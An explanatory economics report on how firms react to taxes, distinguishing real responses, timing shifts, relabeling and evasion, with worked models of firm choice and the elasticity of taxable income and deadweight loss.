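# Real Responses and Relabeling: How Firms React to Taxes and Regulation, and What Their Reactions Show About Their Goals

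## What are real responses, timing shifts and relabeling?

When a government raises a tax or tightens a rule, the affected firms can change their business or change how it looks in the records the government sees. Economists call a change in the business itself a real response. For example, a firm may invest less, hire fewer people or move work elsewhere because the tax has changed the relative costs of these choices. Other firms move a sale from December to January, which is a timing shift, or enter an expense under another heading, which is relabeling, and otherwise operate as before. Reported profit can fall in all of these cases, so anyone who wants to know how the tax affected the economy, or what the firm was trying to achieve, has to tell them apart.

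### The definitions

*Tax Avoidance, Evasion, and Administration* (Slemrod and Yitzhaki, 1999) divides responses to a tax into three groups. In a real substitution response, the tax changes relative prices and the person chooses a different "consumption basket", meaning a different mix of goods and leisure. Avoidance means lowering the tax bill legally without changing the basket, such as by paying an adviser to find deductions for things one does anyway, or by renaming a consumer loan as a home equity loan. Evasion means lowering the tax bill illegally.

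Slemrod and Yitzhaki take the line between avoidance and evasion from Oliver Wendell Holmes, the US Supreme Court justice, who wrote in 1916 that every case falls "on one side of it or the other" once a legal line exists. Someone on the safe side faces no legal penalty for using everything the law permits. Slemrod and Yitzhaki point out that the line is less clear in practice, because sometimes the law is unclear, sometimes it is clear but the taxpayer doesn't know it, and sometimes the authorities let a practice pass. They also mention a rival definition from the economist John Kay, in which evasion means concealing or misrepresenting a transaction, while avoidance means admitting the facts but arranging them so that the tax treatment differs from what the legislation intended. Kay's definition depends mainly on whether the report is honest, though applying it requires knowing what the legislation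 intended.

For a firm, which has no consumption basket, a real response is a change in what it buys, makes or sells, whom it employs, or where it does these things. *Firms' real and reporting responses to taxation* (Lester and Olbert, 2025), a review of accounting research, defines real effects similarly, as changes in behavior that affect tangible transactions between the firm and its stakeholders, above all investment. Relabeling is a change in how a firm classifies or reports an activity while the activity stays the same. The review's example is a firm that records an ordinary expense as research and development to claim a bigger tax credit. A "reporting response" is any change in the reported figures that reflects no change in activity, including false statements as well as relabeling.

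Slemrod and Yitzhaki count moving a transaction into another tax year as a form of avoidance. This report calls it a timing shift and treats it separately, because the income that leaves one year's return appears in another's, while relabeled income usually doesn't reappear. Shackelford, Slemrod and Sallee (2007) also distinguish real responses, relabeling and timing in *A Unifying Model of How the Tax System and Generally Accepted Accounting*. Both relabeling and timing shifts can fall on either side of Holmes's line between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. For example, a firm avoids tax if it waits until January to send a bill, but evades tax if it writes a false date on the bill.

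### One firm, four reactions

A hypothetical furniture maker has sales of $1,000,000 and deductible costs of $800,000, so its taxable income, the amount that is taxed, is $200,000. The government then raises the tax on profits from 20 to 30 percent. The marginal rate, which is the tax on one more dollar of taxable income, rises from 20 cents to 30, so the firm keeps 70 cents of an extra dollar instead of 80.

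The firm had planned to buy a machine that would add $9,000 a year to its profit, after allowing for wear. Its owners will invest only if they expect to keep at least $7,000 a year after tax. They would have kept $7,200 at the old rate but would keep only $6,300 at the new one, so they cancel the order.

The firm could also delay an invoice, for example by delivering a $20,000 dining set in December and sending the bill in January. If it uses cash accounting, which counts income when the money arrives, the sale counts as next year's income and $6,000 of tax is due a year later. This amounts to an interest-free loan from the government, and the higher tax rate makes the loan larger. If the firm had heard of the increase a year ahead, it would have sent its bills early to pay the old rate. Under accrual accounting, which counts income when the firm earns it, the billing date matters much less,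 and the firm might have to delay the delivery itself. *How Do Firms Respond to Corporate Taxes?* finds that taxable income responds more strongly to the tax rate among firms on cash accounting than among firms on accrual accounting.

The firm also spent $10,000 on dinners for customers. Suppose the law allows a deduction for sales conferences but not for entertainment. The bookkeeper enters the dinners as a conference, which saves $3,000 in tax. This may well be legal if there was an agenda and somebody gave a talk, but otherwise it is evasion.

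Finally, a customer pays $5,000 in cash for a table and the firm never records the sale. It saves $1,500 in tax but risks a fine.

| Reaction | What changes in the world | What changes on the return | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the machine | A supplier loses an order, and the workshop turns out less furniture | $9,000 less taxable income in each year the machine would have run | Real response |
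| Delays the invoice | The customer pays a few weeks later | $20,000 less income this year, $20,000 more next year | Timing shift |
| Reclassifies the dinners | Nothing but the heading in the books | $10,000 more in deductions | Relabeling |
| Omits the sale | Nothing but a missing receipt | $5,000 less in receipts | False statement (evasion) |

The reaction that matters most outside the office barely changes this year's return. The other three immediately lower the figures on the return but leave the workshop as it was. A tax inspector who has only the return therefore can't easily tell which kind of response has taken place, unless somebody else has a record of the same thing. Omitting a sale depends on nobody else having such a record. Slemrod and Yitzhaki report that when the US tax authority intensively audited a random sample of 1988 returns, it found that people had reported 99.5 percent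 of their wages and salaries but only 41.4 percent of their self-employment income. Employers send the authority their own figures for wages, but customers who pay cash for a table don't report what they paid.

Love (2025), in *Tax Avoidance Through Corporate Accounting*, studied a Texas reform that gave worker compensation and the cost of goods sold (roughly, the direct cost of making what a firm sells) a tax advantage of 1 percent over other expenses. Firms made no discernible change in the inputs they used, but they relabeled enough costs as "cost of goods sold" to shrink the tax base by 4 percent.

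### Kinks, notches and bunching

Many taxes and rules change at a threshold, and economists have learned a lot by studying the firms near it. A kink is a threshold where the marginal rate changes. If the rate is 20 percent on the first $100,000 of profit and 30 percent on anything above, a firm that earns one dollar over the line pays the higher rate on that dollar only. A notch is a threshold where the total burden jumps. If every firm above $100,000 also had to pay $4,000 for a yearly audit, a firm that earned one dollar over the line would pay the full $4,000 plus the tax on that dollar.

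Both give firms a reason to stay below the threshold, though the notch gives a much stronger one. The result is bunching, which means that more firms report values just on the favorable side of the threshold than one would expect from the smooth spread of firms further away. Bunching is good evidence that firms react to the threshold but poor evidence of how they react, because a firm that reports $99,000 may have turned down an order, held back an invoice, found a new deduction or hidden a sale. Each of these is a different margin, meaning a dimension along which a firm can adjust.

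### Slemrod's hierarchy

The best-known ranking of responses to taxes by size comes from Joel Slemrod's reading of two American reforms. A 1981 law cut the top individual income tax rate from 70 to 50 percent, and the Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut it to 28 percent. Slemrod (1992), in *Do Taxes Matter?*, argued that the economy had responded much less than the keenest supporters of tax cuts expected, and that taxes also give people reasons to misreport income, retime transactions and change the legal form of a business. Slemrod (2002), in *Tax Systems*, gave the full ranking. The timing of transactions responds most, followed by financial and accounting responses, which include shifting income from one tax base to another. Labor supply, saving and investment respond least.

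The evidence for the top of the ranking includes some very large responses. The 1986 law raised the tax on capital gains, which are profits from selling shares and other assets, from the start of 1987. People realized 96.3 percent more gains in 1986 than in 1985 (Slemrod 1996, *High-Income Families and the Tax Changes of the 1980s*). Consumer debt is an example from the middle of the ranking. The same law ended the deduction for interest on consumer loans but kept it for home loans, and a large amount of interest moved from consumer loans to home loans.

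Slemrod offers the hierarchy as his interpretation, and it is best treated as one. Much of the evidence concerns well-off individuals, some of them business owners, in one country and one decade. In 1992 he also recognized two possible explanations for the weak real responses: people may be unwilling to substitute one activity for another, or the reforms may have changed their options in ways that a comparison of tax rates doesn't capture. Later research on firms has found sizable real responses, the type that the hierarchy places at the bottom. Jacob (2022), in *Real Effects of Corporate Taxation*, reviewed 79 studies and found a near-consensus that higher corporate tax rates reduce investment. The estimates that Lester and Olbert collect imply that investment falls by between 0.25 and 1 percent when taxes raise the cost of capital by 1 percent.

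Later authors also use the idea somewhat inconsistently. Slemrod's 2002 version ranks responses by size. Lester and Olbert restate it as a sequence in which firms first alter the timing of transactions, then recharacterize them, and only then change what they do. The sequence is a stronger claim because it implies that firms will make real changes once the easier options run out.

### Hard cases

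The furniture maker's four reactions are easy to sort because they are invented, but some reactions of real firms fit two categories at once.

Some firms respond to taxes by changing their legal form. An ordinary American corporation, known as a C corporation, pays corporate income tax on its profits. An S corporation generally pays none, and its owners report the profits on their personal tax returns. A 1986 law cut the top personal rate, and by 1988 it was below the corporate rate for the first time since the federal income tax began. S corporations filed 22 percent of all corporate tax returns in 1985 and 42 percent in 1990, according to Slemrod's 1996 paper. Most of this increase looks like relabeling, since a bakery that becomes an S corporation bakes the same bread. But the law limits how many shareholders an S corporation may have, so a firm that converts may give up a way of raising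 money and expand less later. The 1986 law also made C corporations less attractive in other ways, so the rate cut wasn't the only cause of the increase.

Or suppose that the furniture maker, facing the kinked schedule above, splits in two. One firm with $200,000 of profit pays $50,000 in tax, while two firms with $100,000 each pay $40,000 between them. If the carpenters, customers and workshop stay the same, the owner has saved $10,000 in tax, less the lawyer's fee, without changing how the business runs. Many tax codes prevent this by adding together the profits of firms under common ownership. The owner might then put the second firm in a brother-in-law's name, which makes the split somewhat more real because the owner could lose that firm to him.

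The hardest case is a plant that a firm builds so that it can book profit there. For many years, a US tax credit left income from Puerto Rico almost untaxed. A drug company could transfer a patent to its affiliate on the island tax-free and then pay the affiliate royalties, which moved profit out of reach of the US corporate tax. Suárez Serrato (2020), in *Economic Effects of Repealing the US Possessions Corporation Tax Credit*, reports that a year before Congress repealed the credit in 1996, it was worth more than all the wages the affiliates paid in Puerto Rico. The factories and jobs were real, though. Grubert and Slemrod (1994), in *The Effect of Taxes on Investment and Income Shifting to Puerto Rico*, explain that a company's ability to shift income there depended on having actual operations there. Their estimates from firm-level data suggest that the chance to shift income was the main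 reason for US investment on the island.

The factory was both a real response and part of the relabeling, and the order of events may not help to separate the two. Lester and Olbert call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since a firm may choose a site and then notice the tax advantage, shift the profit first and build something later to justify it, or plan the two together. Separating them is even harder because jobs on the mainland depended in part on the arrangement for booking profit in Puerto Rico. Over the ten years in which Congress phased out the credit, the companies that had used it cut their total investment by about 10 percent relative to other firms, and their employment in the United States by about 6.7 percent relative to comparable ones.

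Real responses and relabeling are better thought of as two ends of a range. Canceling an order for a machine is near one end, and recording an expense under a new heading is near the other. Most of what firms do to lower their taxes lies somewhere between, because it takes accountants, lawyers, new subsidiaries or staff in a different place. Shackelford and colleagues show in a model that the freedom to choose what to report also affects real decisions, leading firms to favor some, such as riskier investments or a move abroad, partly because they allow more of it.

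Slemrod and Yitzhaki conclude that fine distinctions among the responses are not possible and, for many issues, not crucial. That is reasonable for measuring how much taxable income a tax drives away, but less satisfactory for understanding the firm. A furniture maker that relabels its dinners may want a low tax bill so much that it would try many other ways to get one if an inspector disallowed this one, or its bookkeeper may have picked a heading from a list and never thought about it again. The canceled machine is just as hard to interpret, since owners who simply compare after-tax returns would cancel it without any wish to fight the tax office. What, if anything, can an observer infer about a firm's goals from the kind of response it makes?

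## How does a firm choose between changing its business and changing its reports?

One way to study how a firm makes this choice is to imagine a firm with a particular goal and work out how it would respond to a tax. If the same goal can produce quite different mixes of real responses and relabeling, an observer can't infer the goal from the mix alone.

### A firm with two margins

*How Do Firms Respond to Corporate Taxes?* contains a simple model of this kind. The firm makes two choices. It picks an amount of capital K, which stands in for everything the firm uses in production, and an amount ρ (the Greek letter rho) by which to lower the profit it reports. Capital of K earns a true profit of π(K), which rises with K but by less and less, since a sensible firm takes up its best projects first. With a tax rate of τ (tau), the firm tries to make this value as large as possible:

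V = −rK + (1 − τ)(π(K) − ρ) + ρ − c(ρ)

The first term is what the owners give up by leaving their money in the firm, where r is the untaxed return they could get elsewhere. The second is reported profit after tax. The firm keeps all of ρ because it pays no tax on it this year, but it pays c(ρ) to keep it off the tax return. That cost can include penalties, overtime for the tax preparer and, if the firm has only delayed some income, next year's tax on it. The cost grows faster than ρ does. An accountant may find the first few thousand dollars in an afternoon, but the next hundred thousand may require a lawyer and a new subsidiary. The variable ρ covers relabeling, timing shifts and unrecorded sales, though the example below treats it as relabeling.

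Collecting the terms in ρ makes the firm's problem easier to read:

V = (1 − τ)π(K) − rK + τρ − c(ρ)

Capital appears only in the first two terms and ρ only in the last two, so the firm can settle each without thinking about the other. Another dollar of capital adds π′(K) to profit, of which the firm keeps the share 1 − τ, and it costs the owners r. They stop investing where the two are equal:

(1 − τ)π′(K) = r

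This is the Hall–Jorgenson formula, and it also explains why the furniture maker canceled its machine. The tax discourages investment here because the owners can't deduct r, the return they forgo. If they could, the tax would shrink both sides of the equation in the same proportion, and the tax rate wouldn't affect K.

Another dollar of ρ saves τ in tax and costs c′(ρ), so the firm stops relabeling where

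c′(ρ) = τ

At a tax rate of 30 percent, it will spend up to 30 cents to get one more dollar off the return.

The same limit applies to real changes, though it is harder to see. Suppose the firm cuts investment until its profit is one dollar lower. It loses the dollar, but at a 30 percent tax rate the capital it frees earns 70 cents elsewhere, so the net cost is again 30 cents. Kopczuk (2025) generalizes this in *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity*. Whether taxpayers work less, hire accountants or give to charity, the last dollar they remove from taxable income costs them an amount equal to the marginal tax rate.

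### A worked example

Let π(K) = 20√K, r = 0.5 and c(ρ) = ρ²/400, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. The required return r is 50 percent in total, or about 4 percent a year if the firm commits its capital for ten years.

Since π′(K) = 10/√K, the first condition gives √K = 20(1 − τ). At a tax rate of 20 percent, √K is 16, so the firm uses capital of 256 and earns a true profit of 320. The second condition is ρ/200 = τ, so the firm relabels 40 of that profit and reports taxable income of 280. When the rate rises to 30 percent, √K falls to 14, capital to 196 and true profit to 280. Relabeling rises to 60, and taxable income falls to 220. Of the 60 fall in taxable income, 40 comes from lower true profit and 20 from more relabeling.

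Suppose relabeling costs half as much, ρ²/800, perhaps because the tax code has more overlapping categories. The firm then relabels 80 at the lower rate and 120 at the higher one. Its investment at each rate is the same as before.

| Cost of relabeling | Taxable income at 20% | Taxable income at 30% | Real part of the fall | Relabeled part | Tax paid at 20% | Tax paid at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
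| Too high to attempt any | 320 | 280 | 40 | 0 | 64 | 84 |
| ρ²/400 | 280 | 220 | 40 | 20 | 56 | 66 |
| ρ²/800 | 240 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 48 | 48 |

The differences for the government are large. In the last row, it raises the tax rate by half and collects nothing extra. All three firms have the same workshop and the same goal, the largest V, and differ only in what relabeling costs them. Someone comparing them might still mistake the first for an honest business and the last for a determined tax dodger.

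The same caution applies to *How Do Firms Respond to Corporate Taxes?*, which attributes roughly two thirds of the response of private American firms to relabeling (ρ). That share may be large only because relabeling is cheap.

### Reporting as a gamble

So far c(ρ) has been a cost that the firm can foresee. The cost of evasion is uncertain, because the firm pays a fine only if someone checks its reports. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modeled evasion as a gamble in 1972. In *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo looks back on the model and compares the taxpayer's decision to an investor's choice between two assets. Reported income is the safe asset, because the taxpayer knows the tax on it, and unreported income is the risky one.

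In the version that Slemrod and Yitzhaki set out, the authorities detect a false report with probability p. They then collect the missing tax and a penalty of θ (theta) for each dollar of hidden income. Hiding a dollar therefore gains τ with probability 1 − p and loses θ with probability p. The bet is favorable on average if

(1 − p)τ > pθ

In that case every taxpayer in the model hides something, because a small enough stake in a favorable bet carries hardly any risk. More cautious taxpayers hide less.

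Shlomo Yitzhaki noticed in 1974 that many countries set the penalty as a percentage of the tax evaded, rather than of the income hidden. The loss on a hidden dollar is then θτ, and τ cancels from both sides of the condition. A higher tax rate raises the gain from evasion and the fine in the same proportion, so it no longer makes evasion more attractive. But it does make the taxpayer poorer, and if people take fewer risks when they are poorer, a tax increase should reduce evasion. The early evidence was mixed. Slemrod and Yitzhaki describe a 1983 study by Charles Clotfelter in which evasion rose strongly with the tax rate, and a 1991 study by Jonathan Feinstein that suggested the opposite. Feinstein's is more convincing on this point because he combined audits from two years with different tax schedules. In a single year the tax rate depends mostly on income, so it is hard to separate their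 effects.

Yitzhaki's correction also changes the two-margin model, in which the cost of lowering reported profit doesn't depend on the tax rate. If the cost is mainly an expected fine in proportion to the tax evaded, it can be written as τk(ρ). The firm then hides profit up to the point where k′(ρ) = 1, whatever the tax rate. With k(ρ) = ρ²/80, the firm in the example hides 40 at tax rates of both 20 and 30 percent, so the whole fall in its taxable income, from 280 to 240, is real. An economist who studied only its reaction to the tax increase would see it cut investment without changing its reporting, and would miss the $40,000 it hid at both rates.

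The bigger difficulty is that evasion looks like far too good a gamble. Slemrod and Yitzhaki put the share of American returns audited at about 1.5 percent and the ordinary civil penalty at about 20 percent. If an audit uncovers the furniture maker's unrecorded table, the firm owes the $1,500 it saved plus a $300 fine. Given the small chance of an audit, leaving the table off the books puts the firm $1,473 ahead on average. Few people are cautious enough to refuse a bet like that, yet the US tax authority estimated that only about 17 percent of income tax went unpaid, so we need to explain why people pay.

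Part of the answer is that the audit rate is a poor guide to the chance of detection. Employers report wages separately, so hiding them is almost certain to be detected, and Sandmo cites evidence that people may also overestimate the chance of detection for other income. He adds two motives that the original gamble leaves out or mentions only briefly: shame at being caught, and a bad conscience about cheating even if nobody finds out. When he includes conscience, people hide a dollar only if the expected gain outweighs the discomfort, which works like an additional tax on evasion. This keeps some people honest, but those who do evade still respond to fines and audits in the same direction as people without scruples. It is therefore hard to tell from their responses to policy changes whether they have scruples.

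The gamble also needs adjusting for large companies, because shareholders who have spread their risks widely may care only about the average result. The simple model then implies that the company hides everything or nothing. Slemrod and Yitzhaki show that this no longer follows if the chance of detection rises with the amount hidden. The first hidden dollars are then fairly safe and later ones riskier, which gives evasion a cost curve much like c(ρ). For a cautious taxpayer, one can follow the economist Joram Mayshar and replace the risk with a certain payment that the taxpayer would dislike equally. In both cases, illegal reporting enters the two-margin model as another part of the cost.

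### When one margin changes the cost of another

In the worked example, the firm's choices about its workshop and its books were independent. *A General Model of the Behavioral Response to Taxation* (Slemrod 1998) drops that assumption. In its model, a worker chooses how much to work and how much income to shield from tax, and the cost of shielding a given amount may depend on the worker's true income. For instance, a large deduction for work expenses looks less suspicious beside a large salary than beside a small one. Earning another dollar then also makes the existing deductions easier to defend, which Slemrod calls the avoidance-facilitating effect. This effect acts as a subsidy for working, so the tax discourages work less than the official rate suggests.

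We can add this effect to the example by making the cost of relabeling ρ²/(2π), which falls as true profit grows. This gives the firm another reason to invest. When the tax rate rises from 20 to 30 percent, its true profit falls from 328 to 298, a drop of 30 instead of 40. The firm's goal and production possibilities are the same as before, but now even its real response is different.

Slemrod also considers an extreme case, in which the cost of avoidance depends only on the income a person reports. Suppose a tax office expects every carpenter to report about $40,000 and questions only those who report less. A carpenter who already reports $40,000 can build another table, leave it off the return and face no more questions than before. The extra table is untaxed, so the tax gives the carpenter no reason to work less. The tax can still affect hours by making the carpenter poorer, so Slemrod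 claims only that it has no "compensated" effect, meaning no effect after allowing for the lost income. This holds whatever the carpenter's preferences are. The firm in the example cares only about V, so the lost income doesn't affect its choice either. It would use capital of 400 at any tax rate, and an outsider could easily conclude that its owners ignore taxes when they invest.

Economists can make a similar mistake when they compare tax cuts with pay raises. Slemrod and Yitzhaki point out that avoidance could explain why someone works longer after a raise but hardly reacts to a tax cut that adds as much to take-home pay. A tax cut, unlike a raise, makes shielding income less worthwhile. An economist who overlooks this may think the person is confused about taxes.

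Using one method of lowering a tax bill can also make another harder to use. Slemrod and Yitzhaki describe a model by Frank Cowell in which a legal tax shelter has a fixed cost and a charge for each dollar sheltered. Suppose the shelter costs $10,000 to set up and 10 cents per dollar after that, while the tax rate is 30 percent. It saves 20 cents per dollar after the charge, so it is worth having only for someone with more than $50,000 to shelter. Using it therefore reveals something about a person's true income to the tax office, which makes hiding income riskier. Some users of legal shelters may fill in the rest of their return honestly for this reason alone.

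### Separating preferences from costs

In Slemrod's model, people's response to a tax depends both on what they want and on what avoidance costs them. He concludes that statistical analysis can't separate the two unless the researcher observes something that shifts the cost of avoidance.

Two possible owners of the imaginary firm illustrate the problem. The first has no scruples about relabeling and pays an accountant ρ²/400 to do it. The second pays only ρ²/800 but feels uneasy about relabeling, and the unease is as unpleasant as paying another ρ²/800. Because the total burden is the same, both owners relabel 40 at a tax rate of 20 percent, 60 at 30 percent, and equal amounts at every other rate. A researcher therefore couldn't tell which owner felt uneasy by observing how much each relabels as tax rates change.

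Then new software cuts accountants' fees in half. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the owner without scruples doubles the amount relabeled, from 60 to 120. The uneasy owner goes only from 60 to 80, because the software doesn't reduce the unease. A researcher can therefore tell the two owners apart from the change in fees, which wasn't possible from the changes in tax rates, provided the researcher knows how much the fees fell and for whom.

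Actual tax systems offer some shifts of this kind, though few are so clean. Accounting methods may provide one. *How Do Firms Respond to Corporate Taxes?* treats income as easier to adjust under cash accounting than under accrual accounting, which would explain why firms on cash accounting respond more. But during the study period, 2004 to 2014, American corporations with receipts below $5 million could choose between the methods on their first tax return. Owners who were keen to lower their taxes may have chosen cash accounting for that reason, so the comparison may again mix ease of adjustment with owners' goals.

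Enforcement is a better candidate when the government changes it for reasons unrelated to the taxpayers affected. Kopczuk cites studies of property taxes in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and of tariffs in India in which enforcement changed how strongly taxpayers responded to the tax rate. He warns against attributing such responses to preferences and production methods alone.

### Factories that made relabeling possible

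The avoidance-facilitating effect can be strong enough to lead firms to build factories, and the plants in Puerto Rico are the best-known case. Grubert and Slemrod estimated how far income shifting explained these plants by jointly modeling the decisions to invest and to shift income.

A simplified calculation shows how the chance to shift income could justify a plant. Suppose profit is taxed at 35 percent on the mainland and not at all on the island, and a company shifts x dollars of profit for every dollar of capital in its Puerto Rican plant. The arrangement is harder to defend when the company shifts more profit relative to the size of the plant, so suppose it costs x²/2 dollars per dollar of capital. The company shifts profit until the cost of shifting one more dollar equals the tax saved, which happens at x = 0.35. For each dollar of capital, it then saves about 12 cents in tax and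 spends about 6 cents on the arrangement, for a net gain of about 6 cents. If its investments normally have to earn 10 percent, the plant needs to earn only about 4 percent from making things.

*Unintended Consequences of Eliminating Tax Havens* (Suárez Serrato, 2018) cites a 1993 government report that put the tax credit at about $25,000 per worker. For drug companies, it was over $70,000 per worker.

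Suárez Serrato's own model extends the argument to the mainland. A company that builds a plant in Ohio can book part of the profit in Puerto Rico, so it can accept a lower return on that plant too. Ending the credit should therefore reduce mainland investment even if the official tax rate stays the same. After the repeal, the companies made up only about a fifth of the lost credits by claiming others more aggressively, and they didn't expand into other tax havens. Their effective tax rates rose by roughly 5 or 6 percentage points relative to those of other firms, and they cut investment and American employment, as described earlier.

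Those cuts are good evidence that the two margins were connected. In the first model above, a change in the cost of relabeling has no effect on investment, as each row of the table shows. The mainland cuts could also have happened because plants there depended on the Puerto Rican ones for parts or sales. Suárez Serrato assumes that they didn't, and considers the assumption harmless because the island accounted for only about 1.6 percent of the companies' employment. That is reasonable for most of the companies, but a small plant can matter a lot if it makes an ingredient that the others need.

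## What does the elasticity of taxable income measure?

The elasticity of taxable income (ETI) is the percentage by which reported taxable income rises when taxpayers keep one percent more of each extra dollar. It covers everything they do in response to a tax, from canceling a machine order to reporting a personal dinner as a business expense. Economists took it up in the 1990s partly because it combines these responses. Under certain assumptions, a tax does the same harm however people lower their taxable income, so economists can estimate that harm without separating real responses from relabeling.

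### From hours worked to income reported

The economics of income tax used to center on the elasticity of labor supply, which measures how much more people work when their take-home pay rises. *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates* (Saez, Slemrod and Giertz, 2009) notes that most economists had settled on a value close to zero for prime-age men, though married women's decisions about whether to take a job did seem to respond to take-home pay. If a tax affects only how much people work, and that effect is small, the tax does little damage.

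Reported incomes, however, changed a good deal. The rush to sell shares in 1986 and the switch to S corporations were both large, but a survey of working hours would capture neither. In *The Effect of Marginal Tax Rates on Taxable Income* (1995), the Harvard economist Martin Feldstein therefore studied tax returns instead of hours. He used a Treasury Department panel of more than 4,000 taxpayers to compare the same people before and after the 1986 reform.

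Incomes change for many reasons, so Feldstein compared people whose tax rates fell a lot with people whose rates fell less. Suppose the share of an extra dollar that people keep after tax rises by 40 percent in the first group and 15 percent in the second, while taxable income rises by 45 percent and 20 percent. Both increases are 25 percentage points larger in the first group, which gives an elasticity of 1. Feldstein's estimate from actual tax returns was at least 1 and possibly much higher.

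The main weakness of Feldstein's comparison is that the two groups weren't alike. The reform cut the highest tax rates most, so the people with the largest tax cuts also had the highest incomes, and high incomes can grow faster than other incomes for reasons unrelated to tax. Saez and colleagues point out that the share of income going to the top 1 percent of Americans rose sharply from 1994 to 2000, although their tax rate barely changed. In Feldstein's comparison, any such growth in the late 1980s would count as a response to the tax cut.

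The method also assumes that both groups are equally responsive to taxes. If the second group gets half the incentive but doesn't react, the comparison divides the first group's whole response by only half its incentive, so the estimate is twice that group's true elasticity. Saez and colleagues think this may have happened with the 1986 reform. Their own simple comparison of income shares gives an elasticity of 1.36 for the top 1 percent between 1986 and 1988 but only 0.60 around the 1981 tax cut, and values much closer to zero for the next 9 percent of earners. By 2009 they considered 0.5 to be in the middle to upper part of the range of estimates.

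### Why the kind of response might not matter

Feldstein's more lasting contribution was an argument about how to use the elasticity, which he made in *Tax Avoidance and the Deadweight Loss of the Income Tax*, a 1995 working paper published in 1999. An income tax makes ordinary purchases more expensive relative to leisure, untaxed benefits from an employer, and deductible spending. At a tax rate of 30 percent, someone who takes a dollar's worth of any of these three gives up only 70 cents of ordinary spending. A change in the tax rate alters the 70 cents equally for all three, so economists can treat them as a single good. Taxable income falls when people choose more of that good, and economists can estimate the deadweight loss from the size of the fall without knowing which of the three people chose.

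Feldstein's argument depends on the two-margin model's result that removing the last dollar from taxable income costs a firm as much as it saves in tax, whether the firm does so by investing less or by paying a lawyer.

For a taxpayer with taxable income z and marginal tax rate τ, the formal definition of the ETI is

e = ((1 − τ)/z) × dz/d(1 − τ)

The last term is the change in taxable income for a small change in the net-of-tax rate 1 − τ. The fraction in front turns it into a ratio of percentage changes.

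To work out what it costs to raise revenue, suppose that all firms in a country pay a flat 25 percent tax on profits, that their taxable income is $1 billion, and that the government raises the rate to 26 percent.

If nobody reacted to the one-point tax increase, the government would collect another $10 million. The firms' owners lose about $10 million even though they do react. They cut investment and find deductions, but each dollar they remove from taxable income costs them about as much as it saves, so reacting leaves them hardly better off. Economists call this the envelope theorem. It is exact only for very small tax changes, but it is a good approximation for a one-point change.

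The reaction does cost the government revenue. The net-of-tax rate has fallen from 75 to 74 percent, a drop of about 1.33 percent. With an ETI of 0.79, taxable income falls by about 1.05 percent, or $10.5 million, and the government loses 25 percent of that, about $2.6 million. It therefore gains only $7.4 million, while the owners lose $10 million. The $2.6 million difference is deadweight loss, equal to 36 cents for every extra dollar of revenue.

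In symbols, a small increase dτ would raise z × dτ if nobody reacted. Taxable income falls by e × z × dτ/(1 − τ), and the government loses τ times this amount. As a share of the z × dτ that it hoped for, the loss is eτ/(1 − τ). Dividing the loss by the revenue that the government does get gives

deadweight loss per extra dollar = [eτ/(1 − τ)] / [1 − eτ/(1 − τ)]

With the same tax rate and an ETI of 0.30, the answer is 11 cents. The formula assumes that the tax doesn't change behavior by making people poorer. Saez and colleagues consider this a reasonable simplification because there is little evidence of such effects on reported income. The denominator reaches zero when the tax rate is 1/(1 + e), and raising the rate above that level reduces revenue.

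The cost is higher when the government raises only the top rate. People in the top bracket pay the extra tax only on income above the threshold, but they have as much reason to react as if they paid it on all their income. The top 1 percent of Americans faced a federal rate of 35 percent in 2006. Saez and colleagues calculate that, with an ETI of 0.5, this group's reaction would cost the government 43 percent of the extra revenue it might have expected, and the deadweight loss would be 76 cents for each extra dollar raised.

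Feldstein's own figures were higher. He estimated that the deadweight loss of the income tax was as much as 30 percent of the revenue, over ten times the economist Arnold Harberger's 1964 estimate. He also estimated that raising existing rates might cause a loss of more than $2 per extra dollar of revenue. In the working paper, he claimed that repealing the 1993 tax increase on high incomes would cut the deadweight loss by $24 billion and increase revenue.

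The 1993 law set the top federal income tax rate at 39.6 percent. Given Saez and colleagues' figures for the distribution of top incomes, a cut from that rate would pay for itself only if the elasticity of taxable income (ETI) were about 0.95 or more. Feldstein's estimate from the 1986 reform is that high, but most later estimates are lower.

### Three firms with the same workshop

The imaginary firm from the two-margin model shows that an ETI reflects both real responses and relabeling. Whatever relabeling costs, the firm's true profit is $300,000 at a tax rate of 25 percent, and its owners cut investment by the same amount after a small tax increase. But its taxable income, and the ETI that an economist would measure, depend on the cost of relabeling.

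| Cost of relabeling | Taxable income | Elasticity of true profit | ETI | Deadweight loss per extra dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high to attempt any | $300,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | $0.50 |
| ρ²/400 | $250,000 | 1.0 | 1.8 | $1.50 |
| ρ²/800 | $200,000 | 1.0 | 3.0 | No extra revenue to collect |

The last column uses Feldstein's assumption that whatever the firm spends on relabeling is a loss to society as well as to the firm. This is right for an accountant's time, since the accountant could have been doing something useful, but wrong for a fine, since the government receives the money.

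### Costs that somebody else receives

Chetty (2008), in *Is the Taxable Income Elasticity Sufficient to Calculate Deadweight Loss?*, distinguishes two kinds of cost that discourage people from sheltering income, a term he uses for both avoidance and evasion. A resource cost uses something up, while a transfer cost moves money from the taxpayer to someone else. If a furniture maker pays a $300 fine for hiding a sale, the government gains the $300, so society as a whole loses nothing unless the risk of the fine was itself a burden.

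Private parties can receive transfers too. An executive who takes a nicer office in place of salary pays no tax on it, but shares some of the benefit with colleagues and leaves the office to a successor when changing jobs. A firm with a reputation for tax evasion may lose clients to a competitor. These possible losses make the executive and the firm more cautious about reducing their taxes, but other people gain what the two lose.

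The taxpayer treats both kinds of cost alike and stops sheltering when they add up to the tax rate. Society bears only the resource cost. Let μ (the Greek letter mu) be the share of the cost of the last sheltered dollar that uses up resources, y true income and e_y the elasticity of true income. In the symbols used here, Chetty's formula for the deadweight loss from a small rise in the tax rate, per unit of the rise, is

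(τ/(1 − τ)) × [μ × e × z + (1 − μ) × e_y × y]

The loss depends on a weighted average of the ETI and the response of true income, with weight μ on the ETI. If sheltering consists entirely of real waste, μ is 1 and the formula reduces to Feldstein's, while if it involves only transfers, μ is 0 and the loss depends only on the response of true income.

If the tax rate rises by one percentage point for the firm in the middle row of the table, its owners lose about $2,500 and the government collects about $1,000 more, which leaves $1,500 of deadweight loss. If the owners' relabeling costs are transfers to other private parties, those parties gain about $500, so the loss shrinks to $1,000, or $1 per extra dollar of revenue. If the $500 instead goes to the government in fines, the loss is still $1,000, but revenue rises by $1,500, so the loss per extra dollar of revenue is 67 cents.

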